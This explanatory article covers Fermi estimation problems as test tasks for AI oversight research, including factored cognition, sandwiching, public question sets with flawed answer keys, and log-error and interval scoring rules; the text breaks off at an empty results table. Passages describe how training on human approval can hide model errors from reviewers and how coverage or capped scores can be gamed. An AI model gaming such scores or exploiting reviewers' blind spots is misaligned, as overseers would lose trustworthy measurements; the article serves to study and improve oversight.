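# Fermi estimation problems as test tasks for AI oversight research

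## What a Fermi problem is and why oversight researchers need test tasks

A Fermi problem is a question whose numerical answer people have to estimate, usually by combining rough estimates of simpler quantities. One example is "How many litres of water does a school use in a week?" Hardly anyone knows offhand, but most people can guess how many students a school has and how much water each uses in a day. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) collected such questions as a challenge for AI systems in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* Their worked solution to this one multiplies 516 students by 18 litres a day and seven days to get 65,016 litres. The last few digits are meaningless, and someone who assumed 500 students, 20 litres and five school days would get 50,000 litres, which is the same answer for most purposes.

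Kalyan and colleagues count a question as a Fermi problem when computing the exact answer is impractical or impossible. The philosophers Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, use the term more narrowly, for problems in which the solver multiplies partial guesses. They ask how many penguins would fit into a kitchen, and estimate the answer by multiplying penguins per shoebox, shoeboxes per moving box and moving boxes per kitchen. Multiplication is the main operation in practice, though the solutions that Kalyan and colleagues wrote can also use addition, subtraction and division.

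### Fermi's estimate at the Trinity test

The problems are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, and the best-known example is his estimate of the power of the first atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project set the bomb off in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) recounts that some of the project's scientists had predicted less than one kiloton (a thousand tons) of TNT, some had predicted as much as 45 kilotons, and some had wondered whether the bomb would work at all.

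Fermi watched the Trinity test from a base camp about ten miles away. He wrote in a short memorandum (reproduced in Katz, 2021, *Fermi at Trinity*) that the air blast reached him about 40 seconds after the explosion. He dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet before, during and after the blast. There was no wind, so he could measure how far the blast carried the pieces that were falling when it arrived. The shift was about 2½ metres, which he estimated corresponded to 10 kilotons of TNT.

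How he got from metres to kilotons is not in the memorandum. Katz, who found no later account of it either, reconstructs a route that Fermi could have taken:

1. Light scraps of paper move with the air, so their displacement, together with the thickness of the pressure pulse (roughly 500 metres, which Fermi could have estimated from theory), gives the peak speed of the air. It comes to about 3.4 metres per second.
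2. That speed, the thickness of the pulse and the distance from the bomb give the energy in the blast wave by the time it reached him: about 1.5 kilotons.
3. Only part of a bomb's energy is still in the blast wave at that range. A formula that physicists at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory, had worked out by 1944 puts the share at about 15 per cent, and 1.5 divided by 0.15 is 10.

If this is what Fermi did, his estimate depended heavily on the last step. An early machine calculation in a 1947 Los Alamos report implies a share of only about 1.6 per cent. With that share, he would have estimated about 90 kilotons from the same scraps of paper. Katz suspects that the machine calculation was wrong.

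The true yield took much longer to settle. The official figure was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 from 1963. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) gives the best modern value, 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2, based on thirteen samples of the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) reports 9.1 kilotons, which is close to Fermi's 10 but covers only the fission in the bomb's plutonium core and leaves out the uranium around it. Fermi's estimate was low by a factor of about 2.5 compared with the 24.8 kilotons. Some of that gap is not really his error, since part of the energy left as radiation and never pushed any air, so Katz treats the 10 kilotons as a lower bound.

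Whether a factor of 2.5 is good depends on how error is measured. Fermi problems usually use orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An estimate ten times too high is off by one order of magnitude, and an estimate a hundred times too high is off by two. Base-10 logarithms give the values in between. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it, so the logarithm of 10 is 1, the logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about 0.4. Fermi was therefore off by about 0.4 orders of magnitude, while a guess of 248 kilotons would have been off by one. The official revisions from 18.6 to 24.8 kilotons are small on this scale, totaling about an eighth of an order of magnitude.

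The standard for accuracy is loose, but an answer within a factor of 10 or 20 is often enough to make a decision, as Muehlhauser (2013) points out in *Fermi Estimates*, a practical introduction to the technique.

### Supervising work that is too hard to judge whole

AI safety researchers use these problems for a different purpose, as test tasks for research on overseeing AI. Developers train AI models partly on human judgments. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely, so the results depend on how well the raters judge the answers. Stuhlmüller, founder of the non-profit research organisation Ought, took this as the starting point of a 2019 talk. Developers know how to train a system when they have a clear metric or can easily give feedback on its output, but open-ended work such as a long research report may allow neither.

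In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The methods are still being researched. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a protocol in production.

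Several of the proposals rely on splitting up the work, because a person who cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to judge or produce small parts of it. For example, someone who could not tell whether a 200-page safety assessment is sound might be able to tell whether one table in it supports the sentence underneath.

Factored cognition, the general form of this idea, means solving a hard task by dividing it into small, mostly independent pieces of thinking. The term comes from Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You can look things up and do some sums, but you cannot learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. Now suppose you can also hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. If every copy also has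 100 copies of its own, more than 10,000 people are at work. Together they put in about 2,500 hours, more than a working year, although nobody has thought for longer than 15 minutes.

In this setting, a worker is a person or model that answers one question or sub-question under a limit on time or information. Most workers never see the whole problem. This handicaps them, but it also makes the scheme attractive for oversight, because each worker's step has to be small and explicit enough for someone else to check.

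Nobody knows how much difficult thinking can be broken into parts like this. Ought (2018) described its early trials, mostly on reading-comprehension questions, as exploratory. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles in the case they care about most, judging whether a new AI system is safe. Some parts will still need judgment calls on which experts disagree, and the parts may share a hidden error. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe are weaker evidence than they seem if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption. Existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to account for such shared errors when they recombine the parts.

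### Why the answer has to be known in advance

An answer assembled from several estimates can be badly wrong even if each estimate looked reasonable to whoever supplied it. Muehlhauser gives an example, unrelated to AI, in which he estimates how many new passenger cars Americans buy in a year. He guesses that each car dealership sells 15 cars a month, that each town of at least 10,000 people has 7.5 dealerships, that each county has 300 such towns, and that there are 2,500 counties. Multiplying these numbers together, and then by twelve months, gives just over a billion cars.

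He rejects the result immediately, because 300 million Americans cannot be buying a billion cars a year. The worst error is in the number of towns. An estimate of 300 towns per county implies 750,000 towns with at least 7.5 billion inhabitants. A worker who saw only the question about towns per county would have had little chance of noticing the error, because it becomes obvious only when someone multiplies by the number of counties.

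Muehlhauser then makes a second estimate, starting from the population. He supposes that a third of Americans own a car and that a quarter of those owners bought a new one in the past five years, which gives 5 million new cars a year. The published figure for 2009 was about 5.5 million.

Common sense was enough to reject a billion, but it may well not have been enough to reject 20 million. The published figure showed that the second attempt was good. Overseers will have no such figure for the work they most want help with, since they would hardly need the method if they could check the final answer directly. So researchers who want to know whether a method of splitting up work and reassembling it is effective must first try it on test tasks where they know the answer and the workers do not. Bowkis and colleagues say that most of the projects on their own research agenda need a stand-in task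 with a known ground truth.

Bowman and colleagues show how such a test can run, using a method that Ajeya Cotra proposed called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task where a model is more capable than the ordinary people taking part but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by replacing the experts with an answer key. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. Others answered questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. That was too little time to read the story through, which put competent readers in the position of overseers who cannot see everything. Participants assisted by a chat model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher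 than they did unaided. Without the answer key, nobody could have told whether participants had become more accurate or only more confident in a model that sounded plausible.

Fermi problems are a more natural place to study splitting than exam questions with four options, because they break readily into parts that are often Fermi problems themselves. Kalyan and colleagues give the example of estimating how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest, which requires the volume of the mountain and the volume of a truck. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), a joint project of Oxford University and Ought, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues wanted tasks that reward slow thinking. They listed several merits of Fermi estimation, including that breaking a question into pieces helps and that the true answers are available.

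Researchers can also score answers to Fermi problems by how close they are. Guesses of 9 and 9,000 kilotons for Trinity are both wrong, but the second is far worse, so a researcher can see whether splitting the problem brought workers closer even when none of them got the right answer. Public sets of questions with reference answers already exist, so researchers need not spend months writing questions before starting a new experiment.

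Using Fermi problems as test tasks raises two worries. One is that workers can find the answers without estimating. Anyone can look up the yield of the Trinity test, and a language model may remember it. Evans and colleagues forbade their human participants to look quantities up because this would "trivialize the task". The other worry is that the problems are too easy to divide into parts. Almost anybody can see that a school's weekly water use is the number of pupils times litres per pupil per day times days, but it is not obvious how to divide a legal argument or a research plan. A method may therefore do well on the school question because the question is easy to divide.

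## Where the questions and their answers come from

There are four main public sets of Fermi problems. Kalyan and colleagues released two of them together: RealFP, a collection of problems written by other people, and SynthFP, which they generated from templates. The third set, which is larger than RealFP, is the question bank behind *SciOly Fermi Practice*, an open-source practice website for Science Olympiad, an American school competition with a Fermi problem event. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues introduced the fourth in *Probing LLM World Models* (2025). It consists of 15 questions they wrote about how many small objects fit into everyday containers, and later researchers call it the Guesstimate set.

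| Set | Questions | What comes with each question | Origin of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealFP | 928 | Answer, supporting facts, worked solution | Websites, quizzes and olympiads; annotators added the facts and the solution |
| SynthFP | 10,000 | Answer, supporting facts, worked solution | Formulas applied to a database of about 500 objects |
| Science Olympiad | Over 4,000 | Nearest power of ten, name of the tournament | Whoever wrote the question |
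| Guesstimate | 15 | Answer | Counting by hand |

The answer key for a set of Fermi problems can contain measurements, calculations from known facts, or somebody's estimates, and being close to the key means something different in each case. Fermi problems are often said to have known real-world answers, and Evans and colleagues listed this among their merits as test tasks. That claim does not fit well with Kalyan and colleagues' definition, and Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* describes the quantities as "difficult or impossible to measure directly".

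### Measured answers

The Guesstimate set has the most reliable answer key. Chuang and colleagues combined three items (marbles, M&M sweets and US quarters) with five containers (a one-cup measuring cup, a shot glass, a Starbucks iced tall cup, an Altoids mint tin and a playing-card box). They measured each quantity by hand three times and took the median. The measuring cup holds 62 marbles, 210 M&Ms or 160 quarters. The counts are also consistent across items, since the Starbucks cup holds between 1.75 and 1.82 times as many as the measuring cup for all three.

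Measuring the answer is worthwhile even for a question as simple as how many marbles fit in a cup. A US cup holds 237 millilitres, and a marble 16 millimetres across (a common size) takes up about 2.1 millilitres, so dividing the first volume by the second gives 110 marbles. Both volumes are correct, but this answer is too high by nearly a factor of two because there is air between the marbles.

The set is weak as a test in other ways. All the answers are between 13 and 382, so someone who answered 70 every time would never be off by more than a factor of 5.5. Many people also do not know the objects well. Chuang and colleagues put the questions to 230 participants at an American university and kept only answers from those who were at least "quite familiar" with both the item and the container, which left about 65 answers per question. The same filter would presumably leave fewer in a country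 where Altoids are not sold.

The same paper contains two sets of questions whose answers are published figures. One has 15 questions, mostly about statistics for 2024, and the other has 51 about Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state and Washington, D.C. The answers are definite, but workers have little reason to split the questions into parts. For example, one question gives workers Ford's vehicle sales for the second quarter of 2023, which were 531,662, and has them estimate the figure for a year later. The correct answer is 536,050, so repeating the old number gives an error of less than 1 per cent.

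### Calculated answers

SynthFP's answers are all calculated. Kalyan and colleagues took their 500 or so objects from the website The Measure of Things, with up to eight attributes for each, such as length, volume, weight and speed. They wrote 12 question templates, each with a formula. The formula for "How many x fit in y?" divides the volume of y by the volume of x, and any two objects with known volumes make a question, such as how many Olympic pools fit in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. About half the questions have a further step, because the solution expresses one object's attribute in terms of another's, such as the area of Indianapolis as a multiple of the area of Nauru.

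The arithmetic is reliable, so errors must come from the database or the formula. One of the paper's examples is the number of basketballs that fit in a school bus, and dividing the volumes ignores the seats and the air between the balls. The bigger limitation for oversight research is that 12 templates allow few ways of splitting a question. After seeing a template once, a worker knows how to split every other question made from it. Kalyan and colleagues meant the set as practice for RealFP.

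Some Science Olympiad questions are calculations too. For *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 questions from the practice bank and printed four. One gives the size of a soup can and asks for the total length, in feet, of the labels on all the cans needed to fill an Olympic pool. A pool of 2,500 cubic metres takes about 2 million cans with about a foot of label each, which agrees with the key's answer of 10⁶.

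Another of the four questions has the wrong answer. It asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10¹³. Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so it would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies in a square grid. Under the competition's rounding rule, the correct answer is 10¹⁴, so a team that calculated it properly would lose points.

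### Answers that are themselves estimates

For many questions, nobody can measure the answer or calculate it from known facts. Another question that Epstein and colleagues printed asks how many pounds of ants there are on Earth, if all the humans weigh about a trillion pounds. The key gives 10¹¹, but nobody has weighed all the world's ants. Under the 2024 Science Olympiad rules, the supervisor of each event provides the questions. A Science Olympiad manual, written partly for these supervisors, explains how to make up a question and calculate its answer. It says the solver should have to estimate at least one critical value, so the key to a question written this way is one person's Fermi estimate.

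Kalyan and colleagues collected RealFP's questions and answers from quizzes, Fermi olympiads and websites, including Reddit's estimation forum. Expert annotators then added supporting facts and a solution written as a short program. Kalyan and colleagues warn that the facts and numbers depend on the annotators' life experience and on what was on the Internet, and are not always accurate. They describe the annotations as "one potential way" of approaching the solution.

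For example, their answer key gives 85,090 as the number of people airborne over Europe at any one moment. The worked solution multiplies 1,270,000 people in the air worldwide by 6.7 per cent, which it gives as Europe's fraction of the Earth. But 6.7 per cent is roughly Europe's share of the land. Its share of the whole surface is about 2 per cent, which would give 25,000 people. Neither share is a good guide, since planes are not spread evenly over the globe. Assuming instead that Europe has 30,000 flights a day, each lasting two hours with 130 people on board, would give 325,000, which is also an estimate rather than a known answer.

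The solution to the question of how many cigarettes people have ever smoked multiplies the 6.9 trillion sold each year by 157 years, which assumes that sales were as high in the 1860s as they are now. If sales had grown steadily from zero, the total would be half as large.

Errors of this size are small when answers are judged to within a factor of ten, but they could bias an experiment on splitting. In RealFP the worked solution always produces exactly the answer in the key, so a worker who splits the question as the annotator did, and assumes similar facts, will score very well whether or not the key is right. An air traffic controller who knows roughly how many people are flying over Europe, and answers without splitting, could score worse. Comparing split answers with direct guesses on these questions therefore somewhat favours splitting, which would matter most when the two methods score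 similarly.

### How many RealFP answers are wrong

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, audited part of the RealFP answer key. Of the 557 questions that Kalyan and colleagues had reserved for testing, they kept the 529 whose answers are positive, finite numbers. These answers range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and the largest is well beyond the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The middle half lie between about 60 and 40,000,000.

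The audit used 15 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters each. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged a question if the models' estimates were close to each other but far from the answer key. The middle half of the estimates had to span at most one order of magnitude, and the models had to differ from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30. This flagged 29 questions, or 5.5 per cent, as candidate label errors. Only four of the 29 have a value that can be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others are ill-posed.

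The share of wrong keys may be higher or lower than 5.5 per cent. Even when the models are right about a question, the audit misses any key that is off by less than a factor of 30, so it would probably pass the keys for the airborne Europeans and the cigarettes. It also misses wrong keys on every question where the models disagree. But models trained on similar text can share a mistake, and the audit would then flag a good key. Given these limits, I think considerably more than 5.5 per cent of the keys are wrong by a factor of three or more, but nobody has checked the whole set by hand.

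Removing the flagged questions lowered the models' median error only slightly, from 1.86 to 1.78 orders of magnitude. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), which re-ran the same 557 questions on a current model, also found wrong answers in the answer key, including one for a physics question whose solution uses the wrong formula.

### Questions with more than one right answer

An ill-posed question can have a careful answer in the key and still be useless for scoring. One RealFP question asks how many jelly beans fill a bucket, and the answer key gives 5,583.33. The solution assumes a bucket of 0.67 cubic feet (19 litres, the five-gallon size common in American hardware stores) and a rather large jelly bean of 0.00012 cubic feet (3.4 millilitres). Someone who pictured a child's two-litre seaside bucket and the same beans would get about 590, while someone who pictured the large bucket and one-millilitre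 beans would get 19,000. All three answers fit the question as written, and the highest is more than 30 times the lowest.

The question about a school's weekly water use has the same flaw. The answer key is based on 516 students, and a village school with 50 would use about a tenth as much. Splitting the question between workers can make this worse. If one worker estimates the number of students in a village school and another estimates the water used per student in a boarding school, the product of their estimates fits neither school. Chuang and colleagues largely avoided the problem by naming the objects exactly, as in "standard-sized U.S. marbles" and a "one cup dry ingredient measuring cup".

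Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge that RealFP's cultural context and vocabulary are heavily centred on the United States. For workers elsewhere, some of the measured error will come from picturing a different object than the question intended, such as a different kind of bucket.

### Newer sets

Sentinel is building a new set of questions with better-documented answers. It had 29 questions in May 2026. One is what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. The answer is world cement production (4.0 to 4.2 billion tonnes, from the US Geological Survey) divided by the cement in a cubic metre of concrete (300 to 400 kilograms), then by the canyon's volume (4.17 trillion cubic metres, from the National Park Service). This comes to about 0.3 per cent, with a range of 0.24 to 0.34 per cent at the extremes of the inputs.

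Documentation like this makes it easier to find the error in a wrong answer. One model's estimate for the canyon was about six times too low. Its figure for the canyon's volume was fine, but it used 4 to 5 billion tonnes for world concrete production, which is about right for cement and far too low for concrete.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) instead uses statistics calculated from real-world datasets. Its questions have definite answers, but they do not obviously split into parts, and the set is designed to test how well models express their uncertainty. The older problems are still used. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026), a study of how groups of language models estimate, adapted five of its eight tasks from RealFP's creators.

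### What to check before using a set

A researcher can catch many of these problems before running an experiment:

- Recalculate a random sample of the answers, preferably by a different route from the one in the key. The pennies take a couple of minutes.
- Sort the questions by whether the answer is measured, calculated or estimated, and report results separately. RealFP entries have no label for this, so someone has to read the supporting facts.
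- Ask two or three people what they picture when they read each question, and reword it if their pictures differ by enough to matter. RealFP's licence, which Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *The Fermi Challenge*, give as CC BY, allows others to publish corrected versions with credit.
- Check the units. RealFP's answers are supposed to be in the international SI system, but the printed answer for the school is in litres, and the SI unit of volume is the cubic metre. A program that converted only the worker's answer would record an error of a factor of 1,000.
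- Count the steps in the solutions. Of the 557 test questions in Sentinel's re-run, 386 have solutions with at most two steps and only 49 have five or more, so an experiment on long chains of sub-questions would have few to choose from.

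## Scoring an estimate by its log error

The log error of an estimate A′ is log₁₀(A′/A), where A is the reference answer. A perfect estimate has a log error of 0, an estimate ten times too high has +1, and an estimate ten times too low has −1. The sign shows whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the absolute value is the number of orders of magnitude it is off by. An estimate that is twice the reference answer has a log error of about +0.30, and one that is half the reference answer has about −0.30.

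Scoring an estimate by its difference from the correct answer would not work for a set like RealFP, whose test answers run from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. Someone who is 10 per cent off on the largest answer is off by 10⁸⁹, so their other estimates would have no visible effect on their average error.

Percentage error avoids this but penalises overestimates more than underestimates. An estimate of a positive quantity can be at most 100 per cent too low, but it can be too high by any percentage. If the Trinity test's yield is taken as 24.8 kilotons, a guess of 2.48 kilotons is off by 90 per cent and a guess of 248 kilotons by 900 per cent, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that choosing between forecasting methods by average percentage error systematically favours those that predict too low, and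 recommends using the log of the ratio of the predicted value to the actual value instead.

Scoring by percentage error can strongly favour low estimates. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster was a statistician who knew the process generating the values, and another was a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist's average percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. The equivalent strategy on Fermi problems is to answer almost zero every time, which keeps the error on each question below 100 per cent.

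### Four ways to score the same error

The usual score for Fermi problems is the fp_score, which Kalyan and colleagues introduced along with RealFP:

fp_score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(A′/A)| / 3)

An exact answer scores 1, each order of magnitude of error subtracts a third of a point, and an estimate off by three or more orders scores 0. Fermi's estimate of 10 kilotons would have scored 0.87.

Kalyan and colleagues modelled the score on the Science Olympiad competition, where they say teams lose a third of the points for each order of magnitude of error. The actual rule, in Science Olympiad's *2024 division c rules* (2024), is a little harsher. Teams answer with only a power of ten and get five points for the right exponent, three if it is off by one, one if it is off by two, and none otherwise.

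Fortuna and Bertalanič use two other measures. One counts an answer as correct if it is within half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. The other is the average size of the log error, with each error capped at five orders of magnitude.

| Estimate off by a factor of | fp_score | Science Olympiad points | Within half an order | Log error capped at five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
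| 2 | 0.90 | 5 or 3 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 5 or 3 | Yes | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 3 | No | 1 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 1 | No | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | No | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | No | 5 |

In Science Olympiad scoring, the points for a small error depend on how the numbers round. A number whose first digit is 5 or more rounds up to the next power of ten. Suppose the true answer is 4.9 million, so the correct exponent is 6. A team that calculates 5.1 million writes 7 and gets three points, although it is only 4 per cent off. A team that calculates 500,000 writes 6 and gets all five points, although it is off by nearly a factor of ten. The fp_score has no such jumps and would give the two teams 0.99 and 0.67.

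Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) reuse the fp_score in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* and describe it as giving full marks to any answer of the same order of magnitude as the key. But the formula they print gives full marks only to an exact match.

### The best answer depends on the score

Someone who is unsure of an answer should give different numbers under different scores. Suppose a worker thinks the answer is equally likely to be 10, 100 or 1,000,000. There are at least three reasonable ways to summarise that in one number:

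- The median, or middle value, is 100. It gives the lowest expected absolute log error, 1.67 orders of magnitude.
- The geometric mean is 1,000, because the logarithms are 1, 2 and 6, and they average 3. It gives the lowest expected squared log error. Its expected absolute log error is higher, at 2 orders.
- The ordinary mean is about 333,000. It is the best answer if the score is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, and a poor one under either log score.

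In general, absolute log error favours the median of a person's beliefs, and squared log error favours the geometric mean. Gneiting explains why absolute error favours the median, and the same holds for absolute log error because taking logarithms keeps the numbers in the same order. Tofallis proves the geometric mean result for models fitted by least squares on the log ratio. If the beliefs are symmetric on a log scale, the median and the geometric mean are equal, so the choice between them does not matter.

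Gneiting argues that asking for a "best" forecast and picking the score afterward is not meaningful. Researchers should either announce the score beforehand or ask for a specific summary, such as the median. In a Fermi experiment, they could ask workers for a number that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Otherwise a careful worker who reports the ordinary mean could score worse than a careless one.

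Capping the score can also reward gambling. A worker might put 40 per cent on the answer being 1, 20 per cent on 10⁴ and 40 per cent on 10⁸. Answering 10⁴, the median, has an expected fp_score of only 0.2, because it is four orders of magnitude from both other possibilities and scores nothing if either is true. Answering 1 has an expected score of 0.4. The cap at five orders has the same effect here. The expected capped error is 3.2 orders for answering 10⁴ and 2.8 for answering 1, whereas without the cap it would be 3.2 and 4.0.

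Few people have beliefs like that about how much water a school uses, but such beliefs could arise if a worker cannot tell whether a question concerns one person or everyone alive. When all the possibilities are within three orders of magnitude of each other, the cap never applies and the median is the best answer under the fp_score too. The half-order test encourages gambling much more often, because it rewards picking the most likely range and ignoring everything outside it.

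### Where log errors go wrong

Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so a question whose answer is zero cannot have a log error. That is partly why Fortuna and Bertalanič scored only 529 of RealFP's test questions. Liu and colleagues scored 556, having dropped two with inaccurate keys, so average scores from different papers may cover different questions. If the worker answers zero, it makes sense to give an fp_score of 0, but a program may crash or skip the question instead, and skipping it would raise the worker's average.

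A unit mistake can produce the same score as ignorance. Kalyan and colleagues convert answers to SI units before scoring, so a model can answer in any unit as long as the conversion works. A worker who gives the right volume in litres when the program expects cubic metres is off by a factor of 1,000 and scores 0. Confusing feet with metres lowers the score by only about 0.17. The program can also misread the number itself. If it records "3.2 × 10⁷" as 3.2, it introduces an error of seven orders of magnitude. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that an early version of their own software misread some answers in this notation, and they had to rescore every answer.

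Errors are capped because some are enormous even on a log scale. The models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested on RealFP had a median error of 1.86 orders of magnitude, but their mean error was 3.65 and the largest was 142. In a test of 100 questions, one error of 142 orders adds 1.42 to the uncapped average, which is more than most real improvements would subtract from it. However, under the cap, a method that reduced a model's worst errors from twelve orders to six would get no credit. Reporting the median and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 alongside the capped average would describe the errors more fully.

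People's estimates can have the same problem. Cooke (2026) finds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' single-number forecasts have such extreme outliers that their average may never settle on a stable value as more are added, and that adding experts can make the result worse. This warning applies less strongly to log errors because logarithms greatly shrink outliers, but an error of 142 orders of magnitude shows that some outliers remain too large.

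Keys that record only a power of ten, as in the Science Olympiad set, distort the errors of good answers. If the true value is 4,000 and the key says 10³, a worker who answers 4,000 has a measured log error of +0.60. The set's questions come from *SciOly Fermi Practice*, which follows the competition's rounding rule and records 5,000 as 10⁴, so the distortion should run from about −0.3 to +0.7. Fortuna and Bertalanič give a range of 0 to +1, which would be right if the key always rounded down.

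The rounding error is still big enough to matter. Suppose the true answers are spread evenly on a log scale, as one would roughly expect of quantities covering many powers of ten. A worker who got every question exactly right would then average an fp_score of about 0.90, appear to overestimate by 0.2 orders of magnitude on average, and fail the half-order test on one question in five. Rounding the worker's answers by the same rule before comparing them would give this worker a perfect score.

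### The score that a constant answer gets

Kalyan and colleagues answered every RealFP question with the same constant, trying values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. The best constant, 1,000, had an average fp_score of 0.22. A method's score on this set is evidence of estimation skill only if it is above 0.22.

Even somewhat higher scores may not mean much. Kalyan and colleagues also trained a small neural network to map a question's text directly to a number. It scored 0.32 when trained on both RealFP and SynthFP, but only 0.13 when trained on RealFP alone. For comparison, Muehlhauser's estimate of a billion new cars a year would have scored 0.24.

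An average score of 0.22 has been interpreted as an average error of two to three orders of magnitude. The score can't show this, because a miss of three orders gets the same score as a miss of 87 orders, the distance between 1,000 and RealFP's largest answer. A method that got half its answers exactly right and missed the other half by 30 orders would score 0.5. Converting that score back to an error would suggest an average of 1.5 orders, when the true average is 15.

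The baseline also differs between sets. Answering 70 to every Guesstimate question would score at least 0.75 each time. An average score of 0.7 would therefore be far above the baseline on RealFP and below it on Guesstimate. Computing the best constant takes a few lines of code, and papers that use a new set of questions should report it.

### A score of 0.98 for a meaningless solution

An estimate can score well on one question even if the reasoning behind it is bad. Kalyan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, to write its own facts, sub-questions and arithmetic, and a program then did the arithmetic. One question was how many people are airborne over Europe at any one moment. T5 generated two facts, that around 10,000 people are airborne at any moment and that there are around 10 stations in Europe. It attached the first number to a sub-question about how many flights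 there are in the US, and the second to a sub-question about how many people are airborne. Then it multiplied them to get 100,000. The correct answer is listed as 85,090, so the fp_score is 0.98.

On the question about jelly beans in a bucket, the same model used a much more sensible method but scored far worse. It correctly divided the bucket's volume by a jelly bean's. But it estimated the bucket at 0.005 cubic feet, smaller than a teacup, and made the jelly bean about four times too big, so it got 10 beans instead of the answer key's 5,583. Kalyan and colleagues list the score as 0.00, although their formula gives 0.08.

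Luck like this matters less over a whole set of questions. The solutions that this version of T5 wrote scored 0.04 on average, well below the constant answer, so nobody would conclude from the average that it could estimate. The 0.98 also depends on a doubtful answer key. T5's answer would score 0.83 against the estimate of 325,000 from flight numbers.

Even over a large sample, though, two methods with the same average score could differ completely in whether their parts hold up when checked, which matters for oversight research. Kalyan and colleagues say that automatically grading solutions is infeasible when a model can choose its own facts, since a question may have many valid solutions, and they suggest using human graders. Scoring some of the leaves separately would take less work. A grader can check a bucket's volume against real buckets, and a person reading T5's other solution would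 need only seconds to question the relevance of stations.

### Asking for a range

Workers can also give a range and say how sure they are that it contains the answer. A supervisor with limited time can then recheck the least certain estimates first. Cooke likewise recommends asking experts for probability distributions instead of single numbers.

The simplest test of such ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the reference answer. About 90 per cent of a worker's 90 per cent ranges should contain it. However, coverage is easy to manipulate. A worker can get perfect 90 per cent coverage without providing any useful information by giving a range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ for nine questions out of ten and an obviously wrong range for the tenth.

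An interval score fixes this by charging for width as well as for misses. Epstein and colleagues use one called the Winkler score:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here l and u are the base-10 logarithms of the two ends of the range, and d is the distance in orders of magnitude from the reference answer to the nearest end, or 0 if the answer is inside the range. α is the chance of a miss that the worker is supposed to allow, so it is 0.1 for a 90 per cent range. Lower scores are better. For the question about the weight of the world's ants, the reference answer is 10¹¹ pounds. A 90 per cent range from 10⁹ to 10¹² scores 3, its width. A 90 per cent range from 10¹² to 10¹³ is narrower but misses by one order of magnitude, so it scores 1 + 20 = 21. As a 99 per cent range, it would score 1 + 200 = 201.

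The score is proper, meaning that workers do best on average by reporting what they believe. Raising the top of a 90 per cent range slightly always adds the extra width to a worker's penalty, but reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount if the answer is above the range. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as the worker thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 20, so the best top is where the chance is exactly 5 per cent. By the same reasoning, the best bottom leaves a 5 per cent chance that the answer is below the range, and so a 90 per cent chance that it is inside.

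Epstein and colleagues applied coverage and this score to language models in a benchmark called FermiEval, which uses 500 Science Olympiad questions for calibration and training and 500 for testing. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model (Grok-3-mini according to the text of the paper, Grok-4-fast according to its results). On average, the models' 99 per cent ranges contained the answer only about 65 per cent of the time. Coverage hardly changed when the prompt asked for more confidence, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show:

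| Target | Coverage as stated | Coverage from token probabilities | Score as stated | Score from token probabilities | Score after conformal correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
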